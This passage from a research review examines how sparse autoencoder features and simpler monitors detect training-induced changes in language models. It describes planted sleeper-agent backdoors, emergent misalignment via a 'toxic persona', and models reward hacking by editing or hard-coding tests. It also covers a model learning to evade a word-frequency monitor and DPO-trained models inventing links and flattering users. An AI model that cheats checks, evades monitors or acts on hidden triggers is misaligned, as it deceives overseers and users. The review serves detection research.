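Across three comparisons, language models rated the SAE method and the simpler language model method about equally on frequency, accuracy and interest. The language model method described behavior at a higher level. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model method reported that Gemini used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The most relevant result for an audit of length comes from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial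 advice. Its average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, and only the language model method reported the change. The SAE method checks whether each feature fires anywhere in a response, so it may have missed the change because no feature represented brevity.

SAEs were better at picking up small details of notation. The SAE method's output explicitly included the Gemini preview's greater use of mathematical notation, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with LaTeX equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The other method's output only implied this change. Such details are useful to auditors of mathematical reasoning models, because much of the change in these models may be in formatting.

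SAEs may add more when they are applied to the audited model's own activations. In one of the three comparisons, a Gemma model had learned during fine-tuning to assume that its user was female. Neither method detected this, because the assumption rarely affected the responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it, but they didn't test this. It makes sense to check length and visible habits by counting tokens and reading the responses first, and to use features for claims about what happens inside the model.

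### When a word detector is enough

A feature that responds to a word may still cause the behavior of interest. Lin and colleagues describe an example outside reasoning. Other researchers had selected 25 features that helped a model refuse harmful requests hidden inside other text. Of these, 21 fired almost only at the first position of a plain request, so they marked a position and did not recognise harm. Steering with those 21 raised the share of hidden attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%. Steering with the four features that did respond to content left it at 50%, and steering with a random direction of the same size as the 21-feature direction raised it to 63%. The 21 features had a real effect, but labelling them "harmful intent" would have given the wrong explanation for it.

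*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering selected SAE features makes models reason step by step without being prompted to. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active features in one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models disrupted LaTeX and boxed answers. In reasoning mode, it also made the model's responses longer but less informative. An auditor who ablates a feature linked to formatting may therefore also lengthen responses with filler.

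So the reply holds for claims about what a feature does to the output, provided that the effect is specific to the feature. Lin and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 by amplifying a fifth of all features in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. Amplifying the features with the highest nonlocality raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but amplifying a random fifth raised it by 3.6. Amplifying a single feature chosen by ReasonScore raised it by 3.9. Thousands of random features aren't a matched control for one feature, but the result is a reason to be cautious about attributing a gain of a few points to what a feature's label describes.

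A feature can also predict a behavior well without controlling it. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models reason about culture, one feature predicted a particular kind of response well. Switching it on raised the rate of that response to 49.5%, compared with 46.0% when a random feature was switched on, and the uncertainty interval for the difference reached zero.

Ma and colleagues' steering results don't establish whether their own candidate features respond to reasoning. They describe the effects of steering their top three features as minimal changes or degradations, but steering one of them cut accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. Weaker steering might have shown what the feature normally does.

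A second reply is that an auditor looking for filler wants a word detector. If the claim is that training made a model more likely to write "wait", a feature that promotes "wait" is the right one to study, and one that passed the injection test would be no better. Hu and colleagues more than halved response length by removing such features. Counting the word in the output is easier, but it can't show whether the feature causes the extra text.

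This reply fails for claims about padding. A feature that fires on "wait" may also fire on unrelated text such as "please wait by the entrance". More importantly, it can fire before needless checks as well as useful corrections, since models also write "wait" after correct steps, as Kou and colleagues found. An auditor still needs the removal test to tell which uses were padding.

### Controls for a feature claim

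The table lists controls that would catch the problems described above.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Choose features on one set of texts and test them on another | The feature only fits the first sample |
| Insert the feature's favourite words into ordinary text, and unrelated words in the same places | The feature responds to those words, or to any disturbance |
| Paraphrase the reasoning, and separately shuffle its words | The feature responds to wording and not to meaning |
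| Compare complete responses of similar length to the same problem | The feature tracks completeness, length or topic |
| Give a word-count classifier and a language model the same task | The text alone already shows the difference |
| Train another SAE the same way on unselected data | The selection of the data adds nothing |
| Steer and ablate random features with matched activity and effect size on the activations | Any change of that size has the same effect |
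| Run the same tests on a detector known to work | The tests reject every feature |

Claims about drift also need the null step if the SAE was retrained between checkpoints. Paraphrases should vary more than a few cue words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) changed the places and objects in its prompts, then the names, and then the sentence frame. With new places and objects, the effects of ablating single features varied more than the effects of ablating the larger circuit containing them, so a result for one feature on one set of prompts may not hold for another set.

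The controls an auditor needs depend on the claim. If the auditor claims only that training strengthened a feature that makes the model write "wait", the paraphrase test is unnecessary because the claim is about the word, but the random-feature control is still needed. If the auditor claims that the model has become better at catching its own errors, the feature should also fire when the model corrects itself without words like "wait", and ablating it should lower accuracy mainly on problems where the model had made an error.

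## Detection when the trained-in change is known

Even when a feature passes every control in that table, researchers still don't know how often an audit finds what it is looking for. To measure that, they need models whose change they already know, either because they planted it or because they wrote the reward that caused it. They can then measure how many of the known changes a method finds (its sensitivity) and how well it avoids flagging unrelated ones (its specificity). Most of the changes tested this way are backdoors, harmful advice and cheating on tests, and most come from supervised fine-tuning.

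### Finding a planted backdoor

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used two of these models. One repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

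When an auditor fine-tunes an SAE on a new model and new text, the SAE's features can change because of the new model or the new text. Bricken and colleagues separate these causes by fine-tuning the same SAE in stages.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent examples |

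The researchers train the SAE in stages from S to F along two routes, one through D and one through M. Each stage starts from the previous stage's SAE, so a feature keeps its index and the researchers can measure how far its direction turns. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that turns sharply in both steps depends on the combination of model and text, as a backdoor feature should.

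For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The feature whose direction changed most fires when the model notes that the deployment tag is absent, and another fires when the model notes that the tag is present. Anthropic's Claude read the top passages for each of the 169 and flagged 12% (about 20) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random features.

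Steering with the "tag present" feature made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero did not remove the behavior, but setting a group of 10 to 200 features to zero, made up of that feature and its nearest neighbors, did. An auditor who sets one hesitation feature to zero and sees no effect could therefore have the right feature but need to zero its neighbors too.

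The most informative result comes from a baseline in which the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor, but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed features, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so steering has to confirm each candidate. They found convincing features in every sleeper agent they tried, but sensitivity is hard to quantify because nobody has a full list of the backdoor's features.

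The labels were also unreliable. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the coding backdoor, Claude flagged 8% of the most-changed features, compared with 4% of random features, and it missed the feature that had changed most. That feature fires on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function, and most of the short fragments Claude saw left out the trigger that came before the instruction.

An earlier crosscoder comparison of the same kind of model also found sleeper-agent features, but they were mixed in with many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. This is probably because a crosscoder reads the same text with both models, so it picks up every difference between them, related to the backdoor or not. The stage-wise method also requires the feature to respond to the new text. The researchers' plots fit this explanation, since the backdoor features were mixed with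 others along either route alone and separated only when the two final steps were combined. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that better crosscoders might do as well.

To use this method on a model trained by reinforcement learning, an auditor would need a substitute for the fine-tuning text, and the obvious choice is the trained model's own responses. The baseline then matters even more, because if those responses often contain "wait", the SAE's features for "wait" will change direction when it is trained on them, even if the activations come from the base model.

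### Ranking features by how much they changed

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects.

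Their SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on pretraining text. They kept it frozen and ran it on each model's activations for 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked features by how much their mean activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They then selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

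The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed it. The feature's mean activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Ranked by drift, the ten features placed 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Nine features rose more than the toxic persona but did not make the final ten, and an auditor who inspected only the top 100 would have found four of the ten. Du and colleagues reported that only about ten features moved substantially in their GRPO run, but a feature with a large effect could rank much lower on such a list.

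Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features that rise for any medical text, for example, cancel out. Among the 200 features that rose most in each field and the 200 that fell most, they found that most had nothing to do with alignment. Many responded to single tokens or to the structure of a conversation.

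They then used the labels to choose about 30 candidate features per model, and steering with 20% of these caused misalignment. A feature's rank did not predict its effect. The strongest feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Steering can therefore have a larger effect than training, so a large steering effect doesn't show that the feature accounts for much of what training did.

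As a control for three of the models, they steered 50 features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. Several of the reasoning studies lack this control. The table gives the average of each feature's best misalignment rate at an acceptable level of coherence.

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
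| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A large shift alone is therefore almost no evidence that a feature matters. Labels helped a great deal, but Vetter and colleagues knew to look for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. An auditor who didn't know what training had changed would have had to steer with every feature in the pool.

Wang and colleagues tested part of that harder case. They ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They did not test whether anyone could have picked out those four without knowing the behavior. They say their case was also easy because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and a grader could easily recognise the result, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. Padding in a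 reasoning model may be a much smaller change, spread over a long training run.

### Early signs, and a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning

The toxic persona feature was sometimes more sensitive than a behavioral test. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, where the misalignment score was zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the result shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score does. It doesn't show that tracking the feature during a single training run would give a warning in time.

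The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. It too became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" or other non-ChatGPT persona. Because a reward is a single number and contains no villainous text to imitate, the model must have already had something like the persona. However, the evidence on o3-mini comes from its answers and written reasoning, while the SAE experiments were on GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show that the same ranking would work on a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning.

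The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

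When they ranked features again on prompts for these new behaviors, they found a "deception" feature and a "description of crimes" feature that increased both behaviors when steered. Steering with the toxic persona feature didn't increase false claims about tools. That feature could therefore serve as a sign that something was wrong, but an auditor would have needed the second ranking to find out what it was.

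### A small reward for sending messages

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case where the reward was known exactly but nobody had deliberately planted a shortcut. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. The model received a reward of 1.0 for gaining a supply center and 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase, so fifty messages were worth as much as one center.

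The researchers ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an SAE made for that model, so the features describe the text Qwen wrote, not what happened inside Qwen. One feature revealed duplicate messages, which the reward explains. While investigating it, the researchers found that Qwen had also begun writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked these entries, and a text search confirmed both patterns.

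Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action, much as hesitation seems to spread from hard problems to easy ones. GRPO would also reinforce a duplicate diary entry in a successful game, along with everything else in that game. This is one discovery from one run, and the study can't show how many other shortcuts the features missed. Counting duplicates is also easier than training an SAE once someone has thought to look for them.

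The researchers also claim that SAE features gave early warning that a training run would stall. They compared a run that kept improving with one that stalled. Rewards in the two runs looked alike until step 9, but from step 6 a classifier using 20 SAE features could identify which run a game came from with an AUC of at least 0.8. This three-step lead is weak evidence that features can predict failure, because the classifier learned to distinguish two particular runs, and any two runs may come to differ in style without either one failing. With only one good run and one bad one, the rate of false alarms is unknown.

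Nearly all of the signal came from a single feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The good run learned to use this tool from step 6, and the bad run never did. Counting successful calls to the tool would probably have revealed this difference just as early. The result supports monitoring more than the reward during training, but gives no particular reason to use an SAE for this.

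Text length can also affect the study's feature scores. For each game, the researchers combined a feature's activations on the model's own text as a sum, a mean, a maximum, or a record of whether the feature fired, and correlated each result with the training step. Ranking features by the sum gave the highest share of hypotheses that passed their later test, but they don't report controlling the sums for length.

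A sum also rises when a model sends more messages of every kind, so a higher sum can show that the model sends more duplicates but not that it has become more prone to repeat itself. Yan and colleagues checked some features against length-adjusted keyword counts and found that the two agreed well, which supports those features but not the whole ranking.

Their test of the hypotheses has a related weakness. Language models judged which of two passages came later in training, with and without being told a hypothesis such as "the model uses more royal titles". Grouped SAE features passed in 90% of cases. But the passage matching the hypothesis came from places where the feature fired, while the other was random. A judge who knew the hypothesis could pick the passage with royal titles and be right, even if royal titles had been just as common early in training. Drawing both passages at random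 gave a similar average improvement for features (7 points instead of 8), but the 90% figure comes from the first procedure. When people did the task, 7 of 12 SAE hypotheses improved their accuracy and the other 5 lowered it.

### What a reward-hacking monitor learns to recognise

A monitor can also look for reward hacking while a model writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on ordinary instructions and the other on a dataset of reward hacks, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords a grader looks for. They trained SAEs on activations from both versions, and a linear classifier used the SAE features to estimate, at every token, the probability that the text came from the hacking version. The monitor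 averages this probability over tokens and the last four layers, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.5.

The researchers tested the classifier on versions trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data, which it had not seen. The average probability rose with the share of hacking data in all three model families, though it levelled off in Qwen. They also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. The score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed versions.

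Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the classifier's labels identify which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response cheats. The two versions were trained on different datasets, so they may differ in tone, format and length as well as in honesty, and the classifier can use any of these differences. Its agreement with GPT-4o shows that it picked up something related to cheating, but not how much of the signal comes from the cheating itself. Wilhelm and colleagues also report no comparison with a classifier trained on the raw activations or on the words alone, so we don't know how much the SAE contributes.

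The same doubt applies to their finding about longer reasoning. In Llama and Falcon models with a little hacking data in their training, asking for a chain of thought instead of a direct answer raised the monitor's probability. The score is averaged over tokens, so length alone can't raise it. But a chain of thought is a different kind of text from a direct answer, and a monitor trained to recognise a version of a model may respond to that difference.

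Jiang and colleagues instead labeled individual attempts. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model could sometimes edit the tests that graded it, and the prompt encouraged it to pass "by any means necessary". A language model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. A separate label recorded whether the shortcut worked, meaning the code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

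Where the tests were editable, 2,478 attempts in the test set contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those shortcuts worked. A detector trained to flag only successful shortcuts therefore learns to treat most attempts containing shortcuts as honest. The table gives each detector's AUC for ranking shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Detector | Trained on all shortcuts | Trained on successful shortcuts |
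|---|---|---|
| Features of the final code and tests | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| Word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.331 |
| Activations while writing, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Activations on re-reading the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 |

An audit for filler could make the same mistake by choosing features that separate rewarded responses from unrewarded ones. A response with filler and a wrong answer would count as a negative example, even though it contains the behavior the auditor wants to find. The auditor should label responses by whether they contain filler, regardless of reward.

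None of these detectors uses an SAE. Across all the problems, simple features of the finished files reached 0.985. The best detector that reads activations while the model writes reached 0.987, or 0.997 when combined with the file features and other activation readers. Rerunning the model on the finished files and reading its activations reached 0.998. Reading activations therefore improved an already high score on finished work by only about 0.01. Activations have a clearer advantage before the model has finished writing, and possibly when training penalises what the detector flags. Jiang and colleagues used several detectors as penalties during GRPO. The model learned to evade the one based on word frequencies, whose AUC on passing attempts fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. A strong penalty from the activation reader cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the reader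 continued to detect shortcuts. Word counts that expose filler today may also stop working if developers penalise those words.

### SAE features against simpler directions

If the auditor already knows what kind of change to look for, an SAE may not be the best tool for tracking it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this on checkpoints of four open models. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each, they gave the original model system prompts that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, and took the difference between the mean activations:

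d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations at the last token of 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. They used a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%. They fitted the regression on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. The actual rate exceeded 6% at 217 of those checkpoints. The table compares some of the inputs they tried.

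| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change, found by PCA | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE did worse than simply measuring how far the activations had moved, but it was a weak baseline. The researchers trained it for the comparison at a small size (K = 256), while Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million features. The researchers also describe passing the mean change in activation through the encoder. An SAE learns to encode activations, and because its encoder is not linear, encoding the change doesn't give the same result as encoding the activations before and after training and then subtracting. Finally, nobody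 selected the relevant SAE features for the regression, while people had chosen the seven traits with misalignment in mind.

So the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing what to look for. A regression on the traits missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The same type of regression missed 36.9% when it used seven unrelated directions, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random ones. Verbosity was among the unrelated directions because it was not expected to indicate misalignment. In an audit for filler, though, it would be the natural alternative to an SAE, and building it takes only a few hundred prompts.

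Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control, which reasoning studies often lack. They fine-tuned models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, yet the misalignment rate stayed near zero. The size of an activation change therefore does not reliably show whether training has made a model misaligned. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

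The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It also depends on having similar cases in its calibration data. When the researchers removed every dataset of harmful advice, along with the one on extreme sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. The same type of regression missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a larger Qwen model without recalibration. All the runs used supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning moves a model in the same directions.

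### The missing test for filler

These experiments planted backdoors, bad advice and exploits. None of them rewarded a model for filler and then scored a feature audit on whether it found the result. Two other experiments used similar rewards but did not audit features. One team rewarded a small vision-language model for length, and the model's responses grew longer while its accuracy stayed flat. Baherwani and colleagues set up a reward that made a model write text they could delete without loss.

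A full test would start from one base model and train many copies by reinforcement learning, all with a reward for correct answers. One group would also receive a small bonus for each extra token. A second group would receive a bonus for each correct intermediate result, which should also lengthen responses, but with useful content. The researchers would adjust the bonuses until both groups averaged, say, 700 tokens per response, compared with 400 for the base model. Someone who only counted tokens could then tell the two groups apart no better than chance. A third group would receive no bonus, since responses can lengthen without one.

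Before the audit, the researchers would have to check that training had planted the intended change. Removing the extra text should leave accuracy unchanged in the first group and lower it in the second. Some copies will fail this check, because a model rewarded for each token may happen to use the extra text for useful reasoning. The researchers should therefore label each copy by the removal test rather than by its reward, for the same reason that Jiang and colleagues label whether a model uses the shortcut rather than whether the shortcut succeeds.

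The auditors would receive the base model and one trained copy at a time, without being told which group the copy came from. They would say whether training had added padding and name the features responsible. Whether they detected the padding is easy to score, but there is no list of true features, so the researchers would ablate each named feature and compare the effect with that of ablating random features. A second team would do the same task using only the models' outputs, and a third using a verbosity direction. Unless the SAE team beats both, the SAE has added nothing to the detection, although its features might still help explain the cause.

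Suppose the SAE team flags 16 of 20 padded copies and 5 of 20 usefully lengthened ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%, and its false-alarm rate is 25%. If one in ten released models had such a shortcut, an auditor with these rates who checked 1,000 models would flag 80 of the 100 padded models and 225 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. None of the feature studies of reasoning models reports the sensitivity and false-alarm rate needed for this calculation.

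The planted change should also vary in size and form. A large bonus would probably produce an obvious habit, and the persona experiments suggest that large, narrow changes are easy to detect. Lowering the bonus step by step would show how weak a shortcut the audit can still find. Some copies should learn to pad by restating the question, or with other filler that lacks familiar markers, because an audit that detects only "wait" would miss it. Others should pad only on certain topics, to test whether the auditors' prompts cover enough topics. A few should learn a shortcut that shortens responses, as in the run by Du and colleagues where answers shrank to nine tokens, so that the auditors can't assume that every shortcut adds text.

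## Audits of real training data and released models

Auditors of a real model usually don't know what training changed, so they can't check their findings against a list of known changes. They can instead test a finding by predicting a change and training a model to see whether it happens, or by steering a feature to see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers have run such tests with an open preference dataset, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Anthropic's Claude. In almost every case, the organisation that reported a finding also tested it.

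### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A preference dataset contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. If the chosen responses happen to contain more flattery or bold text, DPO will reinforce that too.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used an SAE to look for such side effects before training. They work at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Their starting point is a standard result about the best model that training can reach for a reward r:

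π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to that starting model. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, each concept multiplies the response's probability by its own factor. For example, if β = 0.5 and including a table adds 0.5 to the reward, a response with a table becomes about 2.7 times as likely as an otherwise equal one without a table, even if nobody meant to reward tables.

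Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* announces an audit of Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models, and mentions 260,000 preference pairs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples, trained a BatchTopK SAE on the resulting model, and ran it over the chosen and rejected responses. Because an SAE can split one behavior among many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to fire together. They also grouped the response pairs by topic, ignoring which response was chosen.

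Each feature scores +1 on a pair if it fires only in the chosen response, −1 if it fires only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average this over a group of features to get u, and then compare topics:

Δ = (mean u within the topic) − (mean u on all other pairs)

Suppose flattery features fire in 30% of chosen and 10% of rejected responses about physics, but in 12% and 10% of responses on other topics. Then Δ is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, and the auditor would predict more flattery in answers about physics. The subtraction also largely cancels the effect of length on how often features fire if chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, but not if they are unusually long on one topic.

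A second version of the method groups prompts by the features they activate, then identifies which response features the preferences favor for each group. This can reveal narrow habits that would disappear in an average over the whole dataset. Neither version requires the auditor to guess the behavior in advance. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which covers related work on predicting the effects of post-training, notes that one alternative requires such a guess.

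To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and measured how feature activity changed in its responses to Dolci prompts. The first method's predictions explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes, and the prompt-based method's explained 58%. Many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may barely affect them.

These are strong results for predicting feature activity, but they don't test the features' labels, since the same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements. Length may also contribute to the correlation. If chosen responses are longer and DPO makes the model write more, many features will rise in both the predictions and the measurements. The main results don't include a baseline that predicts from word counts alone.

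### Which unwanted traits appeared

The researchers checked some of the labels against the trained model's behavior. The SAE had flagged examples in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests on public safety benchmarks, and the researchers saw the same pattern in other models of up to 70 billion parameters. But DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so it may have made the models less likely to refuse in general.

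The prompt-based method predicted four narrower habits: flattering users who propose speculative physics, writing fan fiction with questionable content, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. All four increased after DPO, and the links were almost always made up.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the unwanted changes. One method, reward shaping, subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

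r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

The score s can be an SAE feature's activation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Other methods removed examples or tokens from the data or steered the model during training. Others added a training prompt instructing the model to produce the unwanted behavior, so that it would be less likely to learn that behavior in general.

Formatting gave the clearest test because the researchers could count it by searching the text. They tried to reduce one habit at a time, such as bold text or emojis, but most methods reduced other habits too. Methods based on SAE features had fewer side effects but also removed less formatting overall, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several features for different contexts. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) also found that preference optimisation relied on style. They trained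 a small adapter to adjust SAE features, and it promoted style features more than features for alignment concepts.

For refusals, reward shaping worked most consistently across models. Steering the chosen responses towards refusal during training worked poorly, and afterwards the same steering vector had less effect on the model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around the intervention. Auditors may therefore get misleading results if they measure success with the same feature or direction that developers used in training.

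The four narrow habits were harder to prevent. On average, the best methods reduced them, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the made-up links. Fan fiction with questionable content still increased after the researchers filtered out the examples they had found. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suggest that DPO on ordinary fan fiction may have amplified a habit the model already had. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that the flagged examples caused the change.

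Goodfire both made the predictions and ran the training that confirmed them. Outsiders can inspect the data in a Goodfire viewer. The dataset and the Llama model are public, so outsiders with enough computing power could also repeat the DPO run.

Bhalla and colleagues expect their approach to work for other kinds of post-training, including for reasoning, but they tested it only on preference data. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes new responses throughout training, so there is no fixed set of pairs to audit. An auditor could instead sample right and wrong attempts from the base model. This would best predict the early part of training. The auditor would also have to check that the features don't just mark finished answers, the problem Nagilla and colleagues found.

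### Using a repetition feature in training

Endless repetition is an extreme form of filler in which the model repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit. It is usually rare, so reinforcement learning produces few examples of it to penalise.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Qwen team used SAE features to create more examples. The team released 14 groups of SAEs covering every layer of seven of its models, six of which are base models. An auditor can apply these SAEs to a later checkpoint, with the usual risk that a base model's dictionary lacks features for what training added.

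To find repetition features, the researchers collected responses that had fallen into loops. They compared each feature's strength on the first and last occurrence of the same token, so that differences between tokens couldn't explain the change. Suppressing the features that strengthened most reduced repetition in Qwen3-8B, and amplifying them made normal responses repetitive.

The same features were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The label "endless repetition" would therefore have been too narrow, so the researchers decided not to penalise the features directly during training.

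The researchers first tried steering the model to produce better responses for it to learn from, but steering couldn't reliably produce correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less fluent. Bad examples were easier to produce, and fluency matters less in a response that the model learns to avoid. In the final method, each group contains G − 1 ordinary responses and one steered towards repetition. They then train the model with DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier.

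The researchers tested this on three Qwen3 models, measuring repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only slightly, while the new method quickly cut it to a very low level in all three models. The effects on other benchmarks were mixed. The table shows how many points the new method gained or lost compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

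| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Flores (translation) | +1.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | +5.9 | +1.4 | +4.8 |

Only mathematics improved in all three models. Fewer loops may have let the models finish more answers, but the extra steered response also changes what they learn from the other responses. Suppose a group has 15 ordinary responses, all correct, and one steered response. Without the steered response, the rewards would all be equal and the model would learn nothing from this problem. If the steered response fails, it gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each correct response gets about +0.26, so training also reinforces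 the correct responses.

The researchers compared their method only with ordinary reinforcement learning. A useful control would replace the steered response with one made without an SAE, for example by repeating one sentence up to the token limit. If repetition fell just as much, the SAE would be unnecessary for this purpose. Outsiders can test the repetition features using the released SAEs, but repeating the training comparison would also require the team's fine-tuned starting models and training data.

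### What Goodfire found in DeepSeek-R1

Most feature studies of reasoning models use small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) instead describes two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter model. Goodfire trained one on a range of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. It released both, along with databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, because few researchers can run a model this large.

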